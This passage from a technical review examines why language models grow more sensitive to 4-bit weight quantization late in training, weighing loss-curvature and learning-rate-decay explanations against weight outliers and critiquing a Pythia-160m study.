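where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i and Hᵢⱼ is an entry of the Hessian. The first sum runs over all weights and the second over all pairs of weights. If the errors are random with an average of zero, the slope terms average out. If the errors are also independent, the products of two different errors average out too. Only the squares remain, and their average is step² / 12, so

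expected rise in loss ≈ ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ × stepᵢ² / 12 = (1/24) Σ stepᵢ² × Hᵢᵢ.

Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss for weight i. These diagonal entries sum to the trace of the Hessian, so when every weight has the same step, the expected rise in loss is step² × trace / 24. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) weighted squared rounding errors by curvature in this way. Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues (2026), in *Q-PACE*, use the same formula with one error variance and one trace per layer.

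Suppose every weight has a step of 0.02 and the trace of the Hessian is 6,000. The expected rise in loss is 0.0004 × 6,000 / 24 = 0.1, which raises perplexity by 10.5%. Suppose further training then triples the trace but thins the tails of the weights, so that the step shrinks by a tenth. Rounding now raises the loss by 0.243 and perplexity by 27.5%, more than twice as much as before, even though the outliers are milder and the step is smaller.

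The curvature of a weight depends partly on the activations it multiplies. If a layer computes y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the chain rule gives, roughly,

Hᵢᵢ ≈ average of (xᵢ² × second derivative of the loss with respect to y).

The loss has high curvature with respect to weights that multiply large activations. This fits the AWQ experiment on OPT-6.7B, in which protecting the channels with the largest activations from rounding worked far better than protecting those with the largest weights.

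#### When the formula holds

The slope terms vanish only on average. In any single quantized model the errors are fixed numbers, and the sum of gᵢeᵢ can be positive or negative. The usual argument for ignoring this sum is that long training leaves the slopes close to zero. *BARQ* (2026) keeps the slope term in its bound on the loss and points out that small errors alone do not remove it.

It is reasonable to assume that errors from plain rounding are independent. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over each grid interval, and that there is almost no clipping. GPTQ breaks the independence assumption because it makes later errors cancel earlier ones. It should therefore increase the loss less than the formula predicts, though the increase should still be larger where the curvature is larger.

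The formula also requires small errors. *BARQ* bounds the expansion's remainder by a constant times the cube of the error vector's length. Halving the step divides the quadratic term by four and this bound by eight, so the formula should work better at 8 bits than at 2. For larger changes it can be far off. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the quadratic term with the actual loss of 60-million-parameter models on their original training data after fine-tuning, which, like rounding, changes the weights. The quadratic term usually overestimated the loss, most of all for models trained on the most data.

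Volkova and colleagues tested the formula in training with simulated rounding. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on 74 billion tokens several times, keeping different layers above 4 bits each time. To estimate a layer's curvature, they added random noise to its weights and recorded how much the loss rose. The sum of error variance times curvature had a correlation of 0.98 with the final test loss.

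Curvature was also useful for choosing which layers to keep at high precision. At an average of 5 bits per weight, choosing layers by curvature closed 55% of the loss gap between 4-bit and 8-bit training, while keeping the last layers at high precision closed 2%. The models adapted to rounding as they trained, so this is only indirect evidence about models quantized after training.

### Errors of equal size in different directions

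The expansion can also be written for one particular error vector. Watts and colleagues use the form

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (length of the error)² × curvature in the direction of the error.

If the curvature is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, an error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first axis and by 0.005 along the second. The trace formula averages over all directions, which suits random errors.

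Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, found a case in which the smaller error did more harm. Some recent models look up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens in very large tables. Han and colleagues compressed these vectors to two bits per number and multiplied each decoded vector by a scale. Using the same two-bit codes, they compared the least-squares scale, which makes the error as small as possible, with the norm-restoring scale, which gives the vector its original length.

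Minimising squared error does not necessarily minimise the damage to a model. If a decoded vector points 15 degrees away from the original, the least-squares scale leaves a squared error of 6.7% of the original's squared length but makes the vector 3.4% too short. Restoring the original length raises the error only to 6.8%. Han and colleagues compared the two scales by the divergence between the output probabilities of the original and compressed models. Restoring the length gave a lower divergence in all three models they tested, including Qwen (0.0327 instead of 0.0349) and LongCat (0.0426 instead of 0.0462). The effect is modest, and they measured it on lookup tables, not weight matrices.

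### The claim that more data makes models harder to quantize

Two groups had earlier concluded that the amount of training data determines how much a model suffers from quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and rounded the weights with GPTQ. Their study includes 465 training runs in total, many of them at low precision. For models trained at 16 bits, they fitted the formula

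rise in loss = C × tokens^0.51 / parameters^0.34 × e^(−bits / γ),

where C and γ are constants. Doubling the training data raises the damage by about 42%, and doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 21%. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the damage. AWQ and plain rounding gave the same trend.

For a model of fixed size, the damage from quantization eventually grows faster than further training improves the 16-bit model, and from then on more data makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues estimate that this matters at about 5 bits and below for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Developers do train models for that long. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

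Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Most came from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers took 20 checkpoints from each of six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, up to 206 billion tokens, and quantized their weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They fitted

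rise in loss = 0.017 × tokens^0.53 / (parameters^0.23 × bits^5.5).

The exponent for the number of tokens is almost the same as in the other study. Going from 4 to 3 bits multiplies the damage by 4.9, close to the factor of 4.6 that follows from the step sizes of a grid with a fixed range. Going from 3 to 2 bits multiplies it by 9.3, compared with 5.4 from the step sizes, perhaps because errors at 2 bits are too large for the quadratic formula to hold. Ouyang and colleagues projected severe losses at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

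Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change less and less between neighbouring checkpoints, and suggested that late in training a model comes to depend on small differences that rounding destroys. Kumar and colleagues speculated that the curvature of the loss keeps rising during training, which would make the loss more sensitive to rounding. Neither explanation requires outliers, and neither separates the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate. A falling learning rate would also make the changes between checkpoints smaller, because each update would move the weights less.

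### Damage that rises when the learning rate falls

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the learning rate was the main cause of the trend. Many developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowers it towards zero in a short final phase. Researchers can therefore see what each phase does. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so each additional token is trained on at a lower rate.

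The researchers followed the checkpoints of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They quantized the weights to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, in groups of 128. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the relative increase in loss from quantization grew quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly flat while the learning rate was constant, up to about 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the relative increase rose far above its earlier level within about a trillion tokens, even though the loss of the 16-bit model was improving.

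These results fit poorly with a law based on data alone. With the exponent of 0.53, the damage should more than triple between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, then grow by only 5% between 10 and 11 trillion. SmolLM3 showed almost the reverse. It was trained on roughly 11 trillion tokens, far more than the 206 billion covered by Ouyang and colleagues' fit, though they used the law to make projections at even larger scales.

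The OLMo2 models (1 to 32 billion parameters) were trained with a slow cosine learning-rate decay followed by a short, steep linear one. The damage from 3-bit quantization rose gradually during the first phase and sharply during the second. The pattern was less regular in Apertus (8 billion), whose errors were large and fluctuated from the start, and in Amber (7 billion), whose 4-bit error rose sharply after a brief spike in its 16-bit loss. In both, the damage still grew as the learning rate fell.

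Later training stages can also raise or lower the damage from rounding. For SmolLM3 rounded to 3 bits, training on longer texts reduced the damage, a stage that added general reasoning greatly increased it, and fine-tuning on instructions and preferences reduced it again.

#### Runs that differ only in length

Open models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own 160-million-parameter transformers on educational web text. They trained one model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, which produced a series of finished models trained on different amounts of data. The damage from 4-bit quantization grew slightly during the constant phase and jumped at every decay. After decay, all the models had similar damage.

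They then repeated the comparison in the style of Kumar and colleagues, with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Under the cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of data, as in the original study. Under warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model. Kumar and colleagues had found the same trend with a linear decay as with a cosine one. But a linear decay also lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so that test could not separate the two causes.

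The slower growth at 70M suggests that the amount of data still matters in some cases. Watts and colleagues trained 60M models on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, about five times the ratio in the longest 160M run. Even with a constant learning rate for the first 90% of training, their ordinary models were most sensitive to 4-bit rounding at the largest token budgets. Learning-rate decay explains when the damage jumps, but it does not rule out a slower effect of data in small models trained for very long.

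### A quantized model that is closer but worse

The learning rate has a large effect on quantization damage, even when the amount of data and the schedule are the same. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160M model with several peak rates, and higher rates consistently led to less damage. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar loss at 16 bits, but the model trained at 0.003 was better at 3 and 4 bits. The same pattern appeared in OLMo2-7B after 300 billion tokens, although the damage was smaller there.

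For four of these 160M models, the researchers plotted the loss on the plane through three points in weight space: the final weights, the weights 2,000 steps earlier and the final weights after 4-bit quantization. Quantization moved the weights less in the models with smaller learning rates, but the damage did not depend only on the size of the rounding errors. The quantized versions of these models had a higher loss because the basin around their final weights was much steeper. The difference was greater at 3 bits.

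In the formula that Watts and colleagues use, halving the distance divides the rise in loss by four, so a curvature ten times as high would still make the rise 2.5 times as large. According to the outlier explanation, outliers raise the loss by enlarging the step, which increases the distance. Here the distance and the rise in loss changed in opposite directions.

Distance alone can mislead because it depends on the scale of the weights. If a normalization layer cancels the scale of a weight matrix, doubling the matrix doubles the rounding step and the distance, and cuts the curvature to a quarter. Such rescaling could explain part of the pattern if higher learning rates leave larger weights, but it would not change the rise in loss, which did change. The experiment is small, with one architecture at four learning rates, and each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with 160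 million dimensions.

#### Measuring the curvature

A Hessian for 160 million weights has far too many entries to compute, but one can estimate its trace by multiplying the Hessian by a vector of random +1s and −1s, taking the inner product of the result with the same vector, and averaging over many such vectors. The off-diagonal entries cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace this way on 100 text sequences. The trace was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, closely following the damage from 4-bit quantization. The largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, also rose sharply at every decay. Early in the constant phase it had risen alone, but during decay all of the 25 largest eigenvalues rose. Higher peak learning rates gave a lower trace and a lower largest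 eigenvalue.

For random rounding errors, the trace is more relevant than the largest eigenvalue, because the errors point in every direction and only a tiny part of them falls along the steepest one. This may be why the largest eigenvalue is unreliable on its own. Armstrong found that it was close to zero in Pythia-160m while the model's 4-bit accuracy collapsed.

The learning rate can limit curvature because large steps overshoot the minimum of a narrow valley. On a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − learning rate × h). If the learning rate times h exceeds 2, w overshoots by more each time and training leaves the valley, so the curvature can be at most 2 / learning rate. Watts and colleagues describe evidence that the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix hovers near this limit. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the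 limit tenfold. Language models train with Adam, which rescales every update, so the limit does not apply in this simple form. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the link between decay, curvature and damage from rounding as a hypothesis.

The slope of the loss, which the formula neglects, grows at the end of training with AdamW, but this growth is unlikely to explain the jump. A modified optimizer, AdamC, reduced the growth but left the quantization damage almost unchanged.

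### Ways to make the loss less sensitive

#### Averaging weights

If decay makes a model more sensitive, one remedy is to avoid it and average several recent checkpoints instead. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints at a time, 500 steps apart, from the 160M model trained at a constant rate. At 16 bits, the averaged model was better than a single checkpoint but worse than the models whose rate had decayed. At 3 bits, it had a lower loss than any of them. Averaging released checkpoints of OLMo-1B also helped. The released OLMo2 models that average several final runs degraded less at 3 bits than any of the individual runs.

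*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models each checkpoint as steady progress plus random fluctuation. Averaging checkpoints cancels part of the fluctuation, but the average lags behind the latest checkpoint's progress. With ten checkpoints 500 steps apart, an equal average keeps 10% of the fluctuation's variance and has an average age of 2,250 steps. If the weights instead increase linearly from the oldest checkpoint to the newest, the average keeps 12.7% of the variance and has an average age of 1,500 steps.

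In OPT-125M, the equal average did better at 2 bits, where rounding is coarse and removing noise matters more, while the linear average did better at 4 bits, where recent progress matters more. In OPT-1.3B, an average tuned to balance noise removal and recent progress had better mean results over 2, 3 and 4 bits than both learning-rate decay schedules that Wang and colleagues tried, with the largest advantage at 2 bits.

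The two groups disagree about why averaging works. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that it leads to a flatter basin. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, the curvature stays fixed and averaging reduces the quantization step, because it damps the random fluctuations that lengthen the weight vector and make a coarser grid necessary. Both effects would reduce the damage from rounding, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

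#### Weight decay and sharpness-aware training

Among settings that gave similar loss, higher weight decay also reduced the damage from quantizing the 160M model to 3 and 4 bits, though it had a smaller effect than the learning rate. This agrees with the benefit Ahmadian and colleagues saw in their runs without gradient clipping.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) targets the steepness of the loss directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. Training then favours weights around which the loss stays low, but each step takes roughly twice the compute.

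Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW in 60M-parameter models. After 24 billion training tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the largest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. The SAM models also better tolerated Gaussian noise added to their weights. The size of this noise does not depend on a quantization grid, so outliers cannot have increased it.

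Using SAM only while the learning rate falls kept much of the benefit and added about 10% more computation. The researchers also continued training the released OLMo-2-1B model on 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before quantization, the AdamW version scored 43.2 on a set of benchmarks and the SAM version scored 42.9, but the SAM version's score fell 40% less at 4 bits. Geetika and colleagues found much smaller gains when they briefly trained Pythia-70M. Sharpness-aware variants reduced the rise in perplexity from about 11% to 10.2% with Muon and 10.4% with AdamW.

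The work of Watts and colleagues also comes closest to a reply from the scaling-law side of the dispute, since Aditi Raghunathan, one of its two senior authors, co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Precision*. Their results support both the earlier finding that damage grows with the token budget and the findings of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues on the learning rate. Damage fell as the peak rate rose, even at ten times the rate that gave the best 16-bit model, and lowering the rate over the last 10% of training gave less damage than lowering it over the last 20%. Watts and colleagues do not answer the objection that the schedule distorted the original scaling law.

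### Learning rates and outliers

These results seem to conflict with the evidence on outliers. Vlassis and colleagues found that higher learning rates raised the max-to-median ratio (MMR) with every optimizer they tried, and He and colleagues found that lower rates reduced outliers. If outliers were the main cause of quantization damage, higher learning rates should make models harder to quantize. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the opposite. But the two studies measured different things on different models:

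| | Vlassis and colleagues | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measured as the learning rate rose | MMR of activations at the last linear layer | Rise in loss after quantization |
| Result | Higher | Lower |
| Parts quantized in their tests | Weights and activations, 4 bits | Weights only, 3 and 4 bits |
| Rounding | Absmax, one step per row, no calibration | GPTQ, groups of 128 |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 20 | About 625 |

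The most important difference between the studies is what they quantized. When activations stay at 16 bits, their outliers cannot coarsen any grid, so the damage depends on how sensitive the loss is to weight errors. When activations are at 4 bits, a higher learning rate could reduce the damage from rounding the weights but increase the damage from rounding the activations. Neither study reports how the total damage changes with the learning rate when both weights and activations are quantized.

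Activation outliers may even lower the curvature for most of the weights. Chang and colleagues found that a large outlier makes normalization shrink the token's other activations, and the curvature of a weight grows with the square of the activation it multiplies. Higher learning rates might therefore make the loss less sensitive to weight rounding partly by producing larger outliers. Nobody has tested this directly. Quantizing the models from one learning-rate sweep twice, once with the weights alone and once with the activations as well, would show whether higher learning rates reduce the error from rounding weights but increase the error from rounding activations.

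## Falling kurtosis and collapsing 4-bit accuracy in Pythia-160m

The studies of learning-rate decay tracked the damage from rounding and the curvature of the loss, but not the tails of the weights. In a study published in April 2026, Armstrong tracked the tails in one small model, Pythia-160m, throughout training. Late in the run the weights became much less heavy-tailed, yet the increase in perplexity caused by 4-bit rounding grew from 13% to 517%. Armstrong concluded that weight outliers did not cause this growth, and that the weights had instead drifted into positions that a 16-level grid represents badly. His measurements partly support the first conclusion but give little support to the second.

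### One model at 154 points in its training

Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published 154 checkpoints of each model. Pythia-160m trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. Its learning rate rose for 1,430 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

Armstrong rounded the weights of every checkpoint to INT4 without calibration, using an asymmetric grid and groups of 128, and left the activations at full precision. In a separate test, he rounded the weights to INT8 on a symmetric grid with one step size per row. He measured perplexity on the same roughly 65,000 tokens of the Pile's validation text each time.

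| Step | Perplexity before rounding | INT4 gap | INT8 gap | Learning rate (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110.1 | 1.7% | 0.02% | 69.9 |
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% | 99.2 |
| 30,000 | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% | 91.3 |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 57.2 |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% | 50.2 |
| 83,000 | 34.4 | 19.1% | 0.11% | 44.3 |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 29.0 |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 15.7 |
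| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 10.0 |

Armstrong divides the run into three phases. In the first 7,000 steps, the unrounded model's perplexity falls from more than 60,000 to about 43, and the INT4 gap grows to 6%. Between steps 7,000 and 80,000, perplexity improves slowly to its best value of 33.4, while the gap grows to about 14%. In the last 63,000 steps, the gap rises sharply and the unrounded model gets slightly worse.

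*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) independently reports that the smoothed training loss of Pythia-160m was lowest at step 76,409, very close to Armstrong's best checkpoint at step 77,000. That loss was 2.465, which corresponds to a perplexity of 11.8, about a third of Armstrong's figure. He tested on passages of 512 tokens, a quarter of the length used in training, and his sample may contain unusually hard text. Since he used the same sample throughout, the trend in his perplexities should be more reliable than their level.

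### What the kurtosis test rules out

Armstrong computed the excess kurtosis of the weights at 16 of the checkpoints. Kurtosis rose from 1.2 to 27.9 at step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 at the end of training. In the last phase, its correlation with the INT4 gap was −0.26. He takes this as a direct refutation of the idea that accumulating outliers caused the collapse.

The correlation adds almost no evidence. Not all 16 checkpoints came from the last phase, and even if they had, a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in three.

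The fall in kurtosis is better evidence against growing weight outliers as the cause of the collapse. If outliers had been the cause, the tails should have become heavier as the damage grew, but the worst damage came long after the tails had peaked.

Armstrong overstates the result when he calls the final weights "more uniform". Their excess kurtosis is 3.3, compared with −1.2 for a uniform distribution, 0 for a normal one and 3 for a Laplace distribution. The average for Qwen 0.5B is similar, at 3.2, so the collapsed model's tails are ordinary by this measure.

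Falling kurtosis does not show that the steps shrank, either. Weights with low kurtosis can still have a wide grid, because kurtosis does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. Armstrong does not report the range of each group, which would be the direct measurement. The tails also matter less in groups of 128, where going from a Laplace to a normal distribution with the same standard deviation reduces the error variance by only about 40%.

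#### Weight outliers and activation outliers

The test also provides little evidence about the theory that Armstrong set out to check. Park and colleagues argued that training with Adam produces outliers in the activations, and they measured the kurtosis of activations, whereas Armstrong measured that of weights. He also left the activations unrounded, so activation outliers could not have coarsened any quantization grid in his experiment. He acknowledges this difference and allows that both mechanisms may exist, but still describes his result as refuting their theory.

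*Basic facts about language models during training*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked weights and activations across training checkpoints in an early release of the Pythia models. It covered several sizes, including the 160M model, then called 125M. The MLP (feed-forward) weights developed heavy tails within a few thousand steps and the attention query, key and value weights by around step 20,000, still early in training, while the attention output weights stayed close to normally distributed. The activation outliers were far more extreme than the weight outliers. They grew quickly early in training, then levelled off and slowly declined.

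#### Which weights share a step

Armstrong's definition of a group is ambiguous, which affects how much outliers could matter. He counts the groups "per output row" and calls 128 the standard size in deployment, which suggests that 128 neighbouring weights in one row share a step. But his formula defines a group as a block of 128 columns across all rows, and takes the largest and smallest weight in that block. In a matrix with 768 rows, 98,304 weights would then share one step.

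The larger block would make the error variance almost three times as large for normally distributed weights, and five to six times as large for Laplace weights, which are closer to those in the final checkpoint. A single extreme weight would also make the grid coarser for all 768 rows. Armstrong writes that his code is public, but the paper doesn't link to it, so readers can't check the formula against the code.

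### Why INT8 was not immune

Armstrong describes INT8 as entirely immune to the collapse. The final gap is 517% for INT4 and 0.79% for INT8, a factor of about 650, and he infers that the coarseness of the 16-level grid must be the cause. He argues that a general fault in the weights should have widened both gaps in proportion.

They did, roughly. Perplexity is an exponential, so percentages exaggerate the contrast between a large loss and a small one. Armstrong doesn't convert his gaps into rises in loss, but the conversion only requires the logarithm of 1 + gap:

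| Step | Rise in loss at INT4 | Rise in loss at INT8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.0004 | 160 |
| 77,000 | 0.120 | 0.0011 | 110 |
| 83,000 | 0.175 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 0.385 | 0.0020 | 190 |
| 120,000 | 0.949 | 0.0056 | 170 |
| 143,000 | 1.820 | 0.0079 | 230 |

An INT8 grid has 255 intervals and an INT4 grid has 15, so over the same range the INT4 step is 17 times as large. If the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the step, as the curvature formula predicts, INT4 should raise the loss 17² = 289 times as much as INT8. The observed ratios are somewhat lower, as expected, because each of Armstrong's INT4 grids covered only a group of weights, while each INT8 grid covered a whole row. For normally distributed weights in rows of 768 and groups of 128, the predicted ratio is about 170.

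INT8 damage also grew during training, though the figures are rough because Armstrong reports those gaps to only two decimal places. Between steps 77,000 and 143,000, the INT8 damage grew about sevenfold and the INT4 damage fifteenfold. Most of the growth is therefore common to both precisions. The remaining factor of about two is specific to 4 bits, and may simply reflect errors that had become too large for the quadratic formula. INT8 was still safe in practice, since a 0.79% rise in perplexity is negligible.

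A sweep over the bit widths in between would show whether anything special happens at 16 levels. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran one on the final checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a smaller model in the same family, using plain rounding of the weights with one symmetric step per row. Duan also checked the features, or separately interpretable patterns, that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. A feature survives if its activity before rounding and its activity after rounding, measured on the same text, have a correlation above 0.9.

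| Bits | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss | Features that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0% | 0.010 | 98% |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.022 | 86% |
| 6 | 14.7% | 0.137 | 62% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.54 | 38% |
| 4 | 371% | 1.55 | 15% |

The damage grows with every bit removed, with no sudden jump between 5 and 4 bits. The rise in loss at 4 bits is about 150 times the rise at 8 bits, similar to the ratios for Pythia-160m. Individual figures like these are noisy, though. Duan found that Gemma-2-2B had 5.6% lower perplexity at 7 bits than at 16, although 19% of the features had degraded.

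### How much grid misalignment can cost

Armstrong attributes the collapse in 4-bit accuracy to updates late in training, which move many weights to positions that happen to lie far from the INT4 grid points but that INT8 can still represent accurately. A simple bound on rounding error makes this implausible as the main cause.

If weights are spread evenly over the intervals of the grid, the average squared error is step² / 12. In the worst case, every weight lies halfway between two grid points, and the average squared error is step² / 4. So at a fixed step, misalignment can at most triple the squared error, and with it the expected rise in loss if the curvature stays the same. The INT4 damage grew fifteenfold, so misalignment alone would leave at least a factor of five unexplained. Even the INT8 damage grew by more than this limit of three.

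The actual contribution is probably far below the limit. Nothing in ordinary training pushes weights towards the midpoints, because neither the loss nor the optimizer depends on the grid. The grid also moves with the largest and smallest weights of each group. For normally distributed weights in groups of 128, a step is about a third of the weights' standard deviation, which is small enough to spread the errors almost evenly.

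This argument applies to errors in random directions. Errors of the same size could do more harm if they lined up with the steepest directions of the loss. Armstrong gives no reason why they should, and he says the most important question his study leaves open is what the mechanism is.

### Wider steps or a steeper loss

If misalignment is not the cause, the quantization steps must have widened, the loss must have become more sensitive to errors, or both. A fifteenfold rise in damage would require steps almost four times as wide if the curvature stayed constant. If the steps stayed the same width, the curvature would have to rise about fifteenfold, or somewhat less if the quadratic formula fails at the end.

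Some evidence suggests that the quantization steps did not become much wider. Conjecture found that the norms of the MLP weights peaked between training steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then declined, especially in the smaller models, and attributed the decline to weight decay. A smaller norm does not guarantee a smaller range, and the attention weights varied much more between blocks, growing to large norms in some before levelling off. But a fourfold widening of the average quantization step would be surprising when the weights were mostly shrinking.

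Rising curvature is the more likely explanation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the Hessian trace rose along with the 4-bit damage when the learning rate fell. They built their 160M model to Pythia's specifications, but trained it on different text and with a different schedule. Pythia-160m's learning rate fell from 50% to 10% of its peak between steps 77,000 and 143,000. If curvature had risen in inverse proportion to the learning rate, which is only a crude guide for a model trained with Adam, the damage would have grown fivefold, a third of the observed increase.

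In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong rejects curvature as an explanation. He states that a model can have a largest Hessian eigenvalue near zero and still have a catastrophic INT4 gap. But he reports no measurement of curvature, no method for estimating it and no checkpoint at which the eigenvalue was near zero. His statement is therefore not a finding about Pythia-160m, or a reason to distrust the largest eigenvalue in general. Estimating the Hessian trace and recording the average squared step at each of his 16 kurtosis checkpoints would show how much of the collapse each factor explains.

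#### When the collapse began

Armstrong argues that the collapse began at step 82,000, when the unrounded model stopped improving. He also argues that the falling learning rate cannot have triggered it, because the rate was still 45% of its peak at that step.

This doesn't separate the two causes. A cosine schedule falls fastest at its midpoint, which for Pythia-160m is around step 72,000, only 5,000 steps before perplexity reached its minimum. The learning rate also kept falling throughout the collapse. In the experiments of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, the damage accompanied the decline in the learning rate, so a rate that was at 45% and still falling isn't evidence against their results.

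The other Pythia sizes offer a better test. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports that Pythia-70M reached its lowest training loss at step 50,345, while the loss of Pythia-410M was still falling at step 128,756. If INT4 damage depends on when the loss stops improving, it should rise sharply much earlier in the 70M model and hardly at all in the 410M model. If it depends on the learning rate, it should rise sharply at similar steps in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. Armstrong's test could distinguish these explanations without new training runs, because the checkpoints are public.

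### Schedules that restart the learning rate

Armstrong also continued training from the checkpoint at step 70,000 for another 30,000 steps, under three learning-rate schedules with three random seeds each:

- The control kept the original cosine schedule.
- SGDR returned the rate to its peak every 10,000 steps and let it fall again along a cosine curve.
- Oscillatory Lock-In (OLI), which Armstrong designed, raised the rate to five times its peak for 75 steps, then returned to the original cosine schedule for 300 steps, about 80 times over.

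The control should have reproduced the beginning of the collapse, but its gap at step 100,000 was 12.3%, compared with 47% in the original run. Armstrong used batches of 4 sequences, whereas the original training used 1,024, so each update was much noisier and his 30,000 steps covered about 0.25 billion tokens instead of 63 billion. The control's perplexity before rounding also worsened from 33.7 to 44.0.

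Part of the smaller gap therefore comes from dividing by a worse baseline. After rounding to INT4, the control had a perplexity of about 49 and the original run about 50. The control's mean gap over the 30,000 steps was 7.7%, below the 11.4% of the checkpoint it started from, so the noisy updates apparently made the model less sensitive to rounding for a while. Armstrong says the small batches slowed the divergence without affecting the order of the schedules, but he did not test this.

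| Schedule | INT4 gap at step 100,000 | Perplexity before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 12.3% | 44.0 |
| SGDR | 16.7% | 44.1 |
| OLI | 11.5% | 76.0 |

All three SGDR runs had a larger gap than all three control runs. If the schedule made no difference, this would happen one time in 20. Armstrong concludes that restarting the learning rate makes a model more fragile. But step 100,000 is the end of SGDR's third cycle, when its learning rate had just finished falling, while the control's was still at 29% of the peak. Given the learning-rate findings, a larger gap is expected there. Measuring both schedules at equal learning rates would be a fairer test.

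OLI's advantage is harder to assess. Between bursts, its gap averaged 5.3%, against 7.7% for the control. Armstrong reports p < 0.0001, but his test pools repeated measurements of the same three runs, which are not independent. He also gives no perplexity before rounding for the periods between bursts. The 76.0 in the table was measured during a burst, and he notes that the model did not fully recover within 300 steps. If the model was still much worse before rounding, a smaller percentage gap would not make the quantized model more useful.

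Armstrong concludes that the calibrated size of the bursts decides whether a disturbance helps. The experiment can't support this, because he tried only one size for each schedule, and OLI's bursts were five times as high as SGDR's restarts. His calibration procedure also failed, returning a learning rate of 557.9, about 930,000 times the peak, so he set the size by hand.

Armstrong also suggests that averaging checkpoints helps because the average includes early checkpoints that still suit the grid. This doesn't fit the main averaging experiment of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. They averaged five checkpoints within 2,000 steps of each other, all from a phase with a constant learning rate, so no robust early checkpoint was mixed with a fragile late one.

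### Other runs of the same model

The closest thing to a replication is a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, titled *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*. The first contributor found that 4-bit quantization damaged the final checkpoint of Pythia-160m about four times as much as an earlier checkpoint of similar quality. TinyLlama, another small open model, showed no such effect.

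A second contributor compared training steps 84,000 and 143,000 in the original model and two other public runs, one that changed only the order of the training data and one that changed only the initial weights. The INT4 test used plain symmetric rounding with one step size per row, on 20 short English texts. NF4 is a 4-bit format used in practice that spaces its grid points to follow a normal distribution instead of evenly. The table gives the rise in loss at the two training steps, then the perplexity of the unrounded model on Wikipedia text.

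| Run | INT4 | NF4 | Perplexity before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 → 2.93 | 0.073 → 0.147 | 45.6 → 48.3 |
| Different data order | 0.51 → 0.88 | 0.071 → 0.096 | 45.0 → 47.8 |
| Different initial weights | 0.26 → 1.49 | 0.092 → 0.108 | 44.5 → 51.0 |

The INT4 damage grew in all three runs, so Armstrong's collapse is not an accident of a single run. The increase ranged from less than twofold to almost sevenfold. Changing only the order of the data removed most of the effect, so the learning-rate schedule alone cannot determine how severe the collapse is.

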